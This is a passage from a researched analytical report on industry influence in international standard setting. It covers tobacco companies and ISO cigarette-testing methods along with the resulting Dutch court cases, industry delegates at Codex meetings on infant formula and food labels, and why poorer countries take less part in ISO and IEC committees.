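Carpenter and Moss's test requires a public-interest benchmark, and Europe's tar limits provide it. The current directive, from 2014, aims for a high level of health protection and defines emissions as the substances released when someone uses a product as intended. That definition is much closer to what a smoker inhales than to a comparison between machines. Baker's reply shifts part of the blame to the legislators, with some reason. When the EU tightened its limits around 2000, health groups told it that the ISO method was inadequate, but the EU kept the method because there was no other international standard.

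The evidence of intent and action is unusually good because company staff wrote down what they wanted from ISO and how they would get it, and Bourlas also wrote down what the effort had achieved. Bourlas may have exaggerated to impress colleagues, and ISO might have adopted much the same common method without Philip Morris. Even so, Bourlas's memo connects a commercial aim to a particular change in the readings, which is rare in studies of standards.

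The case is weakest on the shift away from the benchmark. The documents tie the companies to a change of about 1 mg, but the much larger flaw, a machine that puffs gently and leaves the ventilation holes open, was there from the start. The FTC had specified a similar machine before Technical Committee 126 existed. Bialous and Yach cite no case in which the companies defeated a rival draft at ISO that called for blocked holes. Their closest example is the 1989 settlement, in which two companies agreed to leave the test for ordinary ventilated cigarettes unchanged. The files are therefore strong evidence that the industry captured the committee's work and used it to protect a flawed test, but they do not show that the industry created the flaw at ISO.

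### The intense standard and the Dutch lawsuits

ISO's publication of the intense regime in 2018 shows that the industry did not fully control the subject. Canada had required a similar test long before. But the new standard did not replace the old one, and the EU directive still names the older methods. The European Commission has the power to change them in response to scientific developments or new international standards.

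In summer 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, asked the food and consumer product regulator, the NVWA, to enforce the limits using a method that reflects how people smoke. Fourteen other organisations, including medical associations and the city of Amsterdam, joined the request. The NVWA refused, saying that the directive allowed only the ISO methods and that cigarettes passed when tested that way. The foundation sued, and the Rotterdam District Court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

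The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive in February 2022, in case C-160/20. The directive's wording made the ISO methods mandatory. The judges declined to weigh the studies of how much smokers inhale, because the studies were newer than the directive. They also rejected an argument based on the WHO tobacco treaty, which tells governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. According to the Court's press release, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), "the mere fact" that the industry took part in setting the standards at ISO did not make the directive invalid. The Court did not examine the internal documents that might have shown undue influence.

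The foundation won on a different point, which was that the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal. The standards therefore did not bind the general public, although they did bind companies, which could obtain them through national standards bodies. If the standards did not bind the foundation, the national court had to look for a method suited to measuring emissions from cigarettes smoked as intended.

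The Rotterdam court ruled for the foundation in November 2022. Rechtbank Rotterdam (2022) records the foundation's argument that the Canadian method, a WHO method and ISO 20778 were essentially the same test. The judges found that the prescribed method took too little account of smokers covering part of the filter. DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) reported that the court gave the NVWA six weeks to start making sure cigarettes met the limits.

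The Dutch authorities appealed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* lists Philip Morris, BAT and Japan Tobacco companies on the same side of the case. The appeal tribunal asked the Court of Justice what followed if the foundation had been able to read the standards. The Court answered that a party with access to the official text cannot demand another method just because the EU has not published that text. It also held that the public must have free access to standards that a law like this one relies on, and that the EU must pay for that access, according to the Court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026).

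In October 2026 the Dutch tribunal applied that answer and ended the case. Nieuws.nl's *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af* (2026) reported that the NVWA does not have to use the stricter method. The eight years of litigation gave the public a right to read the standards but did not change how cigarettes are tested.

The foundation writes on its website that it hopes the directive will be revised. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) says that the NVWA and the Dutch health ministry agree in principle that the current method is inadequate. *Cigarette emissions* (2026), from France's National Committee Against Smoking, adds that the ruling leaves national regulators less room to rely on other methods, even where these reveal higher exposure. Once a law names a standard, changing the required method therefore means changing the law as well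 as replacing the standard at ISO, and companies that benefit from the old method can oppose the change in the law.

### Heated tobacco and vaping

Newer products depend on machine tests too. Heated-tobacco devices warm tobacco without burning it, and manufacturers promote them as emitting fewer toxic substances than cigarettes. *Assessing the comparability of toxic emissions reduction from heated tobacco aerosols* measured 51 emissions from such a product and compared them with smoke from a reference cigarette. It tested the heated product with a modified form of the intense regime, which has since become a separate standard, ISO 5501-1:2024. Vaping tests use similar settings. *Chemical characterisation of the vapour emitted by an e-cigarette* used 55 mL puffs every 30 seconds for both a vaping device and a cigarette, but the device's puffs were a second longer.

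A company that sells heated tobacco has a reason to prefer high readings for cigarettes. Suppose its device emits 2 units of a toxic substance, while a cigarette emits 10 on the old ISO settings and 30 on the intense ones. The advertised reduction would be 80% on the old settings and 93% on the intense ones. The intense settings may still be fairer, since both products are then tested with similar puffs, but a company's support for a stricter cigarette test would not by itself show concern for smokers' health.

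On 2 December 2026 the Dutch foundation filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors accusing Philip Morris of misleading people about its heated-tobacco device and breaking the advertising ban, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rookpreventie Jeugd doet aangifte tegen Philip Morris* (2026).

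## Food companies at Codex meetings on formula and labels

Researchers who study food companies at Codex have nothing like the tobacco files, so they rely on public records: meeting reports, which include lists of participants, and written comments from countries and observers. Three studies have used these records to examine how Codex revised a standard for baby formula and wrote guidelines for nutrition labels.

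### Who attended

Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children*, counted the participants at five annual meetings of the Codex nutrition committee, from 2015 to 2019. Food companies and their associations supplied 28.5% of the members of national delegations, civil society groups 1.1%, health ministries 21.9%, and other ministries, such as agriculture and trade, 37.2%. Industry also supplied 70.8% of the observers, who cannot vote.

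*Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, de Castro and colleagues, 2022) covered 11 meetings of the same committee, from 2009 to 2019. On average, 42% of participants, including both delegates and observers, represented private interests. In the five years covered by both studies, industry's share was about 43% in each team's figures. The two teams classified participants separately, so their close agreement makes the overall count fairly reliable.

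Industry delegates were common in every income group except the poorest. The table adds up attendance at the five meetings that Boatwright and colleagues studied, so a person who attended all five counts five times.

| Country income | Delegations | Delegates | From industry | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| Lower-middle | 75 | 235 | 66 | 28.1% |
| Upper-middle | 90 | 342 | 112 | 32.7% |
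| High | 152 | 489 | 133 | 27.2% |

Wealthier countries had more industry delegates in total, as Boatwright and colleagues write, but largely because more rich countries attended. Upper-middle-income countries had the highest industry share, while lower-middle-income and high-income countries had almost the same share as each other. The low-income share is based on only 40 attendances. Of the 12 civil society delegates, ten came with lower-middle-income countries and none with rich ones.

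Boatwright and colleagues report that "74 countries" sent delegations in which industry made up at least half, but 74 is almost certainly the number of such delegations over five meetings, or about 15 per meeting. An average of only 68 delegations attended each meeting, and in the yearly table that Silva and colleagues published, just 24 countries reached half at any meeting between 2015 and 2019, for a total of 62 times. The gap between 62 and 74 probably reflects how hard some delegates were to identify. In 2019, for example, Vietnam listed 11 people without an employer, and Boatwright and colleagues traced five of them to industry through an internet search. That brought industry's share of the delegation to 12 out of 21, or 57%, whereas Silva and colleagues put it at 35%.

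The averages in Silva and colleagues' study can also mislead because they leave out years in which a country brought nobody from industry. Sudan's average of 100%, for example, comes from a single meeting. When every year is included, Germany, which hosts the committee, had the highest industry share among the countries that attended regularly, at 68%. Thirty of the 37 regular members brought someone from industry at least once.

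A large company could be represented in several ways. Nestlé employees sat in the Swiss, German, Kenyan, New Zealand and Australian delegations during the period. Nestlé also belonged to all 22 member associations of International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), the observer organisation that represents formula makers. Some people changed roles between meetings. One Russian delegate represented an industrialists' union in 2016 and the government from 2017 to 2019.

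Industry had a smaller share of the national delegates at the Codex labelling committee. Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, found that it made up 16.1% of them at meetings between 2016 and 2023, compared with 13.5% for health ministries and 0.9% for civil society. Industry's share of observers was 84.2% according to the abstract but 63.1% according to the results section. The ratio of industry to civil society observers is about seven to one in both, so the discrepancy seems to come from how many observers were counted as intergovernmental. Seven industry organisations attended every meeting in the study, but no civil society organisation did.

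### Labels that advertise another product

Follow-up formula is a milk drink for babies from six months old. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Standard for Follow-up Formula* (1987) covered products for these babies and young children. Sales have boomed since the 1980s, although WHO has long maintained that such products are unnecessary. New Zealand proposed a revision in 2010, and an expert review, *Compositional requirements of follow-up formula for use in infancy*, found that the old standard no longer matched scientific knowledge. The revised version has separate rules for formula for "older infants", aged 6 to 12 months, and drinks for children aged one to three.

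Labelling was the most contested part. Many countries restrict the advertising of infant formula, in line with a code that the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted in 1981. A company can get around these restrictions by advertising a toddler drink in a tin that looks almost the same as its infant formula tin. WHO calls this cross-promotion. The charity Helen Keller International told the nutrition committee that manufacturers commonly number their infant, follow-up and toddler milks 1, 2 and 3. Kenya and Tanzania reported that similar labels had caused infants to consume unsuitable formulas by accident.

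India, Nigeria and Sudan supported a ban on cross-promotion, and the committee at one point accepted a statement prohibiting any form of it. The United States objected that Codex had no definition of the term and that using it could create unnecessary barriers to trade. The European Union, Argentina, New Zealand and ISDI said a ban would make the standard too prescriptive. ISDI also considered rules on the text, images and colours of labels "very subjective". The United States, the EU and France opposed any reference to a 2016 World Health Assembly resolution on the subject, arguing that the Assembly had only "welcomed with appreciation" WHO's guidance, not approved it.

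In 2019 the labelling committee agreed that Codex lacked a clear definition of cross-promotion, and Australia proposed alternative wording. Eleven delegations that had supported the ban then agreed to drop the term "in the spirit of compromise". They included Burkina Faso, Cambodia, Norway, Switzerland and Mali, which had earlier described cross-promotion as a well-established business strategy for selling infant formula.

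Opponents had the word removed, but much of the ban survived. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Standard for Follow-up Formula for Older Infants and Product for Young Children* (2023) requires labels to distinguish each product clearly from infant formula, "in particular as to the text, images and colours used". The EU had asked for such rules, and ISDI had objected to them. The labelling of one product also may not refer to another, including by numbers or images. In Codex usage, "labelling" covers promotional material displayed near the food as well as the package. However, the standard does not mention shared brand names, so companies can still argue that a common brand is not a reference to another product.

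Governments can write a plainer rule. Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ), the two countries' joint regulator, is reviewing its rules on formula for young children. FSANZ's *P1066 Supporting Document 2* (2026) sets out a ban on stage numbers and on using names, numbers, pictures or words on the label to advertise other products. It also sets out a requirement for text, pictures or colours that distinguish the product from infant formula. At Codex, Australia had supplied the compromise wording and New Zealand had called a ban too prescriptive.

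The argument over WHO documents also ended in a compromise. The new preamble states that WHO guidelines and World Health Assembly resolutions "were considered" and may give countries further guidance. It also asks countries to take the 1981 marketing code into account, as their national context allows.

### Protein

The 1987 standard required between 3.0 and 5.5 grams of protein per 100 kilocalories, which later research found to be too much. High protein intake in infancy can lead to excess weight gain. Too little protein is dangerous where the rest of a child's diet is poor, and Kenya and Tanzania warned that families in such places often water down formula.

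Industry was divided. ISDI argued that a minimum of 1.65 grams of protein was enough for growth. The International Dairy Federation, whose members supply milk, defended a higher maximum as safe. Egypt, whose delegation included people from Nestlé, PepsiCo and Coca-Cola, supported lower levels. Other countries objected that manufacturers would replace the protein with carbohydrate, possibly sugar. If a product's energy content is fixed, calories removed with the protein must be replaced, and a gram of carbohydrate supplies about as many calories as a gram of protein.

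The committee settled on 1.8 to 3.0 grams for older infants. According to Boatwright and colleagues, 13 countries, one member organisation and five observers had favoured the 1.8-gram minimum. For young children, the standard sets the same minimum and no maximum.

A separate dispute concerned a footnote that lets some milk-based formulas for older infants go as low as 1.6 grams after an evaluation. ISDI, supported by Vietnam and Malaysia, wanted to replace "clinically evaluated" with "scientifically substantiated", which would have made it easier for companies to rely on research they had sponsored. The International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), which campaigns for breastfeeding, wanted assessments to be independent of manufacturers. ISDI lost this point, since the final footnote calls for a national or regional authority to assess the formula "based on clinical evidence".

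### Added sugar

Brazil, Norway, Switzerland and Helen Keller International wanted to limit sugars other than lactose, the natural sugar in milk, to 10% of the carbohydrate in drinks for young children. Canada warned that a preference for sweet food starts in early childhood. But Australia and New Zealand wanted to delete a sentence against adding sucrose or fructose. The United States argued that drinks not based on milk tend to taste bitter and need other sugars, and that "sweet taste" was subjective and unenforceable.

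Six countries and one industry observer supported a higher carbohydrate limit of 14 grams per 100 kilocalories, citing recommendations from an expert group that had worked with formula companies. Boatwright and colleagues also criticise a guidance report involving the Early Nutrition Academy, a scientific association, because Nestlé, Danone and other manufacturers had funded it and its disclosure statement declared no conflict of interest.

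The final text for young children sets the carbohydrate limit at 12.5 grams, but national authorities may allow up to 14 grams in products with less than 3.0 grams of protein. Sugars other than lactose should not exceed 2.5 grams, or 20% of the 12.5-gram limit. Authorities may halve this to 1.25 grams, the 10% Brazil and its allies had wanted for everyone. A 200-millilitre cup could therefore contain up to about 3.5 grams of these sugars under the main rule. Sucrose and fructose "should not be added", and manufacturers may not add any ingredient to sweeten the drink.

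The rule is looser for older infants. Manufacturers should not add sucrose or fructose unless the formula needs them as a source of carbohydrate, in which case they may make up to 20% of the carbohydrate.

A commercial motive does not always produce a weaker standard. The International Dairy Federation supported a 10% limit on added sugars and a preference for lactose. This position was good for children's health and also for dairy farmers, since lactose comes from milk.

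### Adoption in 2023

The Codex Alimentarius Commission (2023) recorded unanimous support for the revised standard that November. Several members, including powerful ones, had still lost on points they cared about, and they entered reservations, which record a member's disagreement without blocking adoption. The United States objected to a sentence of the preamble and to the carbohydrate rules for drinks not based on milk, which it said lacked scientific support. Costa Rica and Panama also objected to parts of the preamble. The EU, Norway and Switzerland thought the maximum for vitamin A in young children's drinks was too high.

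Whether the outcome served the public depends on the benchmark. Compared with the 1987 standard, the new one lowers the protein range and adds controls on sweetness and labels. But if the products are unnecessary, as WHO holds, any standard may help to sell them. IBFAN's *Codex green-lights wasteful, sweetened, Ultra-Processed drinks for older babies* (2023) makes that argument. Yet IBFAN also credits its own lobbying for the references to the marketing code in Codex standards on food for infants and young children. This claim of influence, from a group with very few people at the meetings, needs the same proof as a claim about industry influence.

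### Warnings on the front of the pack

Front-of-pack labels give shoppers a quick guide to a food's nutritional value. Chile uses black "stop sign" warnings for food high in sugar, salt or fat, while Australia rates foods with stars. In 2016 Codex began to consider international guidelines, and Costa Rica and New Zealand chaired the working group. For *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling* (2019), Thow, Jones and colleagues interviewed 28 people involved in the subject internationally, who expected the guidelines to have a high impact.

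The main dispute was over warnings. Dairy, juice and other food associations wanted labels to show a food's good points too, and some called warnings alarmist or discriminatory. Costa Rica and Paraguay also preferred to emphasise positive features. Consumers International argued that "high in sugar" labels helped people understand what they were buying, and asked Codex to include them in its definition. The International Association of Consumer Food Organizations wanted guidelines that would help governments defend such warnings in trade disputes. It objected to positive claims because they can make unhealthy food look healthy.

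The working group reported that 12 countries favoured including warnings and 14, counting the EU, opposed it, but it did not name them all. According to Boatwright and colleagues, the final guidelines do not settle whether warnings are covered. They permit symbols, graphics and text about nutrients or overall nutritional value, and call for "scientifically valid consumer research". They do not give countries with warning labels the explicit support they wanted, or give opponents a prohibition.

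The guidelines exclude infant formula, follow-up formula and foods for special medical purposes, and leave other exemptions to governments. ISDI had argued that front-of-pack labels would discriminate against special dietary foods. IBFAN also wanted formula excluded, but out of concern that a favourable rating could help to promote it. Both got the exclusion, so the final text alone is not enough to tell which of them, if either, brought it about.

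### Industry delegates and national positions

If industry delegates steered their governments, countries that brought them should have taken the commercial side more often than other countries. As a rough check, the table counts the delegations that Boatwright and colleagues' formula study listed on each side of the labelling and sugar disputes. Canada and the EU appear on both sides of the sugar dispute.

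| Delegation | Labelling: health side | Labelling: commercial side | Sugar: health side | Sugar: commercial side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one industry delegate | 6 | 15 | 8 | 10 |
| No industry delegate | 12 | 8 | 11 | 1 |

Countries with industry delegates leaned towards the commercial side. The delegates may have influenced them, but a country with a large dairy or formula industry may both invite its companies and defend their exports. *Globalization, first-foods systems transformations and corporate power* gives several examples of dairy-producing countries contesting Codex standards. The coding is also partly circular, because Boatwright and colleagues identified the commercial side by its arguments about trade and industry growth.

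There were many exceptions. Switzerland argued for the strict sugar limit in 2017, when industry made up 80% of its delegation by Silva and colleagues' count. Nigeria, Norway and Sudan also had industry delegates but opposed cross-promotion. South Africa and the EU brought nobody from industry to any of the 11 meetings Silva and colleagues studied, yet both took the commercial side on labelling. A delegation without industry members may still have been lobbied, since companies can approach a ministry at home before the delegation leaves.

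Boatwright and colleagues acknowledge that their study "does not establish causality". They had no minutes and could not observe informal talks or how the chair chose speakers. They also selected the three most contested issues, where industry faced organised opposition, so the study would have missed any clauses where companies got what they wanted unchallenged. WHO funded the work, and its own guidance was at stake in the labelling dispute. This matters little for the headcounts but is a reason to check how the researchers classified the arguments.

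The removal of "cross-promotion" comes closest to showing industry influence. ISDI opposed the term, the committee dropped it, and the final text was weaker on shared branding as a result. But the removal can be traced only to the labelling committee's objection and Australia's proposal. Industry supplied a quarter of Australia's delegation that year, but no published document shows that those delegates wrote the proposal or asked for it. The evidence shows that companies were present and had an opportunity to influence the standard, but it doesn't show what the standard would have contained without them and falls well short of proving capture.

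### Codex's reply

Codex's public answer to the charge, *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?*, explains that observers from industry, consumer groups and universities contribute expertise, but that "final decisions are taken by members' delegations", which governments nominate. This correctly describes the rules, and it fairly answers critics who count industry observers as if they could vote.

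It is a weaker answer to concerns about the national delegations. Industry representatives held 316 places on government-approved delegations at the five nutrition meetings. In at least four cases, a country's only representative came from the food industry.

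## Why poorer countries take less part, and what follows

A country participates in standard setting when it joins committees, sends people and attends regularly. Whether it is represented depends on whether the people acting in its name put forward what its firms, consumers and regulators need. A country whose only Codex delegate works for a food company has participated in the meeting, but its consumers and health ministry may have had nobody there to speak for them. A foreign company may even fill the seat. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) cites reports of large technology companies hiring consultancies in countries where they have no office, to take part in the national standards bodies. Influence, as before, means a change in a standard's text or timing that would not have happened without the country.

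### A survey of 116 national standards bodies

Between March and June 2025, the World Bank and ISO surveyed ISO's members about their work in 2024. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* gives the results by income group. The committee figures cover technical committees of ISO and IEC, and the delegate figures cover people sent to plenary meetings of ISO committees.

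| Country income | Bodies that replied | Committees joined, mean (median) | Delegates sent, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 24 | 20 (3) | 9 (1) |
| Lower-middle | 28 of 42 | 41 (5) | 14 (3) |
| Upper-middle | 34 of 47 | 125 (48) | 65 (5) |
| High | 41 of 60 | 228 (70) | 525 (58) |

The mean number of committees a national body sits on is 11 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, and the median is 23 times as high. For delegates, the ratio is about 58 by either measure. In every income group, a few very active bodies pull the mean well above the median. The mean is therefore the better guide to who attends meetings, and the median to what a typical national body does.

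The World Bank writes that high-income countries participate in 84% of ISO's technical committees and low-income countries in 7%. Those percentages match the two groups' means divided by ISO's 270 technical committees. Using the medians would give 26% and 1%. The accompanying text suggests that the counts also include ISO's 509 subcommittees, in which case all these percentages are too high.

Five of the 13 bodies in the low-income group joined no committee. The group's median was three, so seven bodies sat on three committees or fewer, and the other six must account for more than 90% of the group's total. Only 54% of low-income bodies replied, compared with 67% to 72% in the other groups. If the bodies with the fewest staff were the least likely to reply, the true gap is wider than the table shows.

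Joining a committee also costs less than attending its meetings. On average, standards bodies from high-income countries sent more than two delegates for every committee they joined, while those from low-income countries sent fewer than one delegate for every two committees.

### Costs, and reasons to attend

Full membership of the IEC can cost $60,000 a year, according to *Governance and Inclusiveness of International Standard-Setting*, Alshadafan's 2023 doctoral thesis on participation in the IEC. Travel and hotels cost extra, and a standards body in a poor country often has no company to pay for them.

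But removing the fee has not been enough. Since 2001, the IEC has let non-member countries join an affiliate programme for free. Affiliates may adopt certain standards and have a limited right to comment on drafts. Alshadafan found that 102 countries had taken part. Between 2004 and 2019, three of them became full members and 14 became associates, and affiliates submitted a total of 58 comments, fewer than four a year. They made more use of the finished standards. Of the 85 countries active in the programme, 52 had adopted some.

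Removing the need to travel has not been enough to even out participation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core standards, is open to anyone and makes decisions by email, but the World Bank reports that 80% of its 7,831 participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America. Regular participants spend about nine hours a week on the work, and the organisation estimates that people need 15 to 20 years of involvement to feel confident about its processes. Few people can give that much time unless an employer pays for it.

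Employers pay for experts to take part when they expect something in return. In high-income countries, national bodies join committees mainly because industry asks them to. Bodies in low-income countries more often cited a national standardisation strategy (54%) or a direct government decision (46%). None of them cited proposals from civil society as important, compared with 29% of bodies in high-income countries. A country where no company makes medical scanners has few experts to send to a committee on scanners, and little to lose if the committee chooses one test over another.

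Many poorer countries also take part for a different purpose. Influence over the content of standards mattered to 62% of bodies from low-income countries, compared with 83% of those from high-income countries. Among the low-income bodies, 69% saw cooperation with other countries as a main benefit, and 46% valued early knowledge of standards they might adopt. A delegate sent to learn may do the job well without changing the draft.

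The way national standards bodies are funded may widen the gap in participation. According to the World Bank, bodies in high-income countries get 39% of their revenue from selling standards and 13% from testing and certifying products. The shares are 9% and 25% in low-income countries, and 7% and 37% in lower-middle-income countries. A body that relies on testing fees has good reason to keep its few engineers in the laboratory instead of sending them to committee meetings. This explanation is plausible, but the World Bank does not show that bodies with more certification income join fewer committees, and bodies in low-income countries get more of their revenue from their governments (about a third) than from testing and certification.

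### Where the gap meets industry presence

Having few companies limits a poor country's participation in committees and also affects whom it sends. Private-sector representatives make up 57% of delegates from high-income countries but only 20% of those from low-income countries, while staff of the national standards body make up 49% of the low-income group. If these shares hold for the average delegation, the standards body of a high-income country sends about 300 company representatives a year, and that of a low-income country sends about two. Industry's share varies more with national income here than at Codex, where it was about as high in delegations from lower-middle-income countries as in those from rich countries.

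Industry therefore dominates ISO partly because of which countries take part. More delegates from poor countries would probably lower the share of company employees, at least until companies began to fill those seats too. The gap between rich and poor countries also extends to people from outside the private sector. On the same assumption, the average high-income body sends about 225 of them, and the average low-income body about seven.

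ISO's own records show large differences between subjects. The table covers standards begun in 2015 or later.

| Sector | Low-income share of countries on committees | High-income share | Committee members from industry | Average years to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and agriculture | 13.1% | 54.7% | 60.2% | 2.0 |
| Non-metallic materials | 9.3% | 51.8% | 62.6% | 2.6 |
| Transport | 3.3% | 80.4% | 76.7% | 2.9 |
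| Mechanical engineering | 2.5% | 67.9% | 80.4% | 2.6 |
| Information technology, graphics and photography | 1.4% | 85.8% | 69.3% | 2.3 |

Low-income countries are 24 of ISO's 173 members, or about 14%, so their share in food and agriculture is almost proportional. In information technology their share is only 1.4%. The average committee in that sector has nine or ten countries, so this amounts to one low-income country for every seven or eight committees. The World Bank finds that low-income countries' share falls as products become more complex, which is consistent with countries taking part in sectors where they have producers. A flight to a meeting about cocoa costs as much as a flight to one about software, so fees and travel alone would produce a similar gap in every sector.

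Even in food and agriculture, 60% of committee members come from industry. Poor countries can be represented on a committee at close to their share of the standards body's membership while most of the committee's members are still company employees.

### Speed, secretariats and adoption

The World Bank also analysed data on every standard ISO has published and reports three correlations. Standards take about three days longer to go from proposal to publication for each additional country on the committee, whatever that country's income. They are published three to four months sooner, on average, when the committee's secretariat is in a high-income country. Countries are also more likely to adopt a standard, and to buy many copies of it, if they helped to develop it.

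The delay is small, since ten more countries would add a month to a process that usually takes more than two years. The extra countries may not cause it at all, because a subject that affects many economies attracts more participants and also gives them more to disagree about. The sector table doesn't suggest that poor countries slow the process, as food and agriculture has the largest low-income share and the shortest average time.

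Secretariats in rich countries may be faster because they have more staff. They may also have easier work, such as revising old standards in fields where the same companies have met for decades. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar projects, or the same committee before and after its secretariat moved. Speed is also a poor measure of fairness, since a committee can finish early because nobody with an objection attended.

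The correlation between participation and adoption has a similar weakness. The World Bank looked at whether each country had taken an active part in writing the five standards that sold best there. Taking part might give a country a standard that suits it, and train people who then promote that standard at home. But countries also choose committees whose standards they already expect to need. A country with a large car-parts industry will join the committee on car parts and buy its standards, but it would probably have bought them without joining.

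These correlations don't show whether a standard's content would have been different if more poor countries had helped write it. Finding out would require tracing drafts and comments to particular countries, as in the Codex studies.

### Early information and a single national voice

In the best-known theory of who wins at ISO, *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli argue that influence depends less on a state's economic power than on how well its own standards system fits the international one. ISO and IEC settle a standard's scope early and its details later, and seldom reopen earlier decisions, so a company that hears of a project late can change very little. Because members vote and object as countries, a company also has more influence if its whole national delegation supports it.

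Most European countries have one national standards body, organised much like ISO, which tells companies about new projects and reconciles their views. The United States has several hundred competing standards organisations. They share advance news from ISO only with their own members, and no one has the authority to settle a common American position. The theory therefore predicts that European companies will do better than American ones at ISO, although the two economies are about equally powerful.

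Büthe and Mattli (2010) tested this in *Standards for global markets* with a survey they had carried out in 2001 and 2002. They received 1,385 replies, a response rate of 32%, from standards managers in five industries, including chemicals and medical devices, in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain.

More than 11% of European firms, but less than 7% of American ones, typically heard of a new international standard at the preliminary stage. By the public enquiry, the last chance to change the text, 83% of European firms knew about it, but less than 70% of American firms did. First drafts differed from existing practice more often for American firms than for European ones. On both sides of the Atlantic, at least 73% of firms rated early involvement as important to their success. After adjusting for exports, firm size, likely switching costs and earlier committee experience,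 Büthe and Mattli found that European firms were almost seven percentage points more likely to be "often" involved.

Under 2% of both European and American firms said they often asked their government for help. Sixteen per cent of European firms said they often asked their national standards body, compared with 3% of American firms. This supports the view that national organisations matter more than diplomatic weight.

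American standards organisations have blamed their losses on the way Europeans vote. Each European country has its own vote at ISO and IEC, and AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies, reported American complaints that these countries increasingly voted as a block. Block voting could explain some of European firms' later success, but not why they heard of projects sooner.

Büthe and Mattli's best argument against explaining influence by national power alone comes from accounting. American interests tend to prevail in international financial standards, they write, where the United States has the more unified domestic system (*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, The Regulatory Review, 2011). National power alone is hard to square with a country winning in one field and losing in the other. But the size of America's capital markets might also explain its success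 in accounting.

The survey is 25 years old, relies on companies' own accounts of their influence, and included no poor countries. Büthe and Mattli expected rich countries to outnumber poor ones and play a much greater role, because travel, time and technical expertise cost money. They set those factors aside because every country in their survey could afford them. Their claim that economic power does not determine influence therefore concerns competition among rich countries.

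The theory implies that paying for delegates from poorer countries to travel to meetings will achieve little if nobody at home has read the draft and settled a position on it. A well-organized national system isn't enough either. Almost all developing countries have an official government standards body, an arrangement that looks more European than American, yet most send hardly anyone to the meetings.

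### Wealth and industry at IEC

Alshadafan's thesis comes closer to testing why countries take part, because it includes members at every level of income. Its main data are the votes that participating members cast in IEC committees each year from 2000 to 2018. Alshadafan used regression to relate the number of votes to income per head, exports of electrical goods, population, democracy and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

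In this model, a coefficient of *b* on income, exports or population means that doubling it multiplies the expected number of votes by 2 to the power *b*. Other things being equal, the results are:

- income per head: coefficient 0.53, so doubling it goes with 44% more votes;
- population: 0.36, or 28% more votes;
- electrical exports: 0.07, or 5% more votes.

Exports differ more between countries than income does, so comparing a doubling of each slightly understates the importance of exports. But even for a typical difference between countries (one standard deviation), higher income is associated with 88% more votes and higher exports with only 16% more. The thesis's abstract emphasises industrial capability, but its full model gives much more weight to wealth. Exports look important on their own, with a coefficient of 0.30, but most of that disappears once the model includes income and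 the other factors.

Wealth is a broad measure, however, because rich countries have more laboratories, engineering schools and large companies, and the model cannot separate their effects on voting. Participating members must also vote, so a country's vote count mainly reflects how many committees it has joined.

Votes against a draft are a better measure of a country's readiness to contest it, because they need a technical justification. High-income countries cast 95% of these votes, and China, Russia, South Africa, Mexico, Brazil and India cast the other 5%.

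IEC has tried to narrow the gap with online tools as well as the affiliate programme. Between 2010 and 2022, countries that were low- or middle-income in 2000 increased their participating memberships of IEC committees from 1,242 to 1,353. High-income countries increased theirs from 2,088 to 2,648, so their share of the total rose from 63% to 66%. Alshadafan concludes that the measures were at best slightly effective and mostly helped countries whose economies were already growing. The poorer countries' share might have fallen further without the measures, but the thesis has no comparison group to test this.

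### China and the role of the state

China was a participating member of 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and of 763 in 2024, more than any major Western country. Its ISO leadership posts, meaning secretariats and convenorships, rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, the third-largest total. These figures come from *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), a report by the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute. At the IEC, China sat on 90% of committees in 2024 but held only 15 secretariats, while Germany held 38.

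China shows that a country can take a full part without being rich per head. It fits Alshadafan's model better than its income alone would suggest, because the model also includes population. In 2018, China had roughly 16 times Germany's population and a fifth of its income per head. Given those differences, the model predicts that China would cast about 14% more votes than Germany. A very large country can have many advanced companies and well-trained engineers even if its average income is modest.

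Industrial and scientific capability explains much of the rise. Countries with more patents and scientific papers tend to hold more leadership posts at both organisations. The United States Studies Centre finds that, by that measure, China is still under-represented and European countries are over-represented.

The Chinese state has also encouraged participation by offering companies subsidies or tax credits based on how many experts they send or how many proposals they submit. Similar support may have inflated China's numbers of patents and papers, so these measures of capability are not entirely independent of state effort. South Korea followed a similar path earlier. According to the World Bank, its government tied exports and public purchasing to national quality standards from the 1960s, and the country became a regular author of international standards only after decades of industrial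 growth.

India's record suggests that ambition and scientific output are not enough to gain leadership in international standard setting. Its government made such leadership a goal in 2018, and the country ranks third in the world for scientific and engineering papers. In 2024 it held 24 leadership posts at ISO, which put it 15th, and none at IEC. It did better on ordinary participation, ranking 11th at ISO. China's posts also lagged behind its research until about 2009, so India may be at an earlier stage.

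The three explanations therefore seem to work together. Wealth pays for attendance, industry supplies experts who have a reason to attend, and governments can speed up participation where an industry already exists. Most low-income members of ISO have none of the three, so they have no comparable route to participation.

China's larger presence has not brought equal influence, as far as outsiders can tell. American companies questioned for a study that the US Congress ordered in 2021 saw little increase in China's effective influence at ISO and IEC, though they compete with Chinese companies and had good reason to report one. They were more worried about the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards committees complained of dozens of low-quality proposals. A separate study found that Chinese companies' share of written contributions there rose from 4% in 2002 to 55%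 in 2021.

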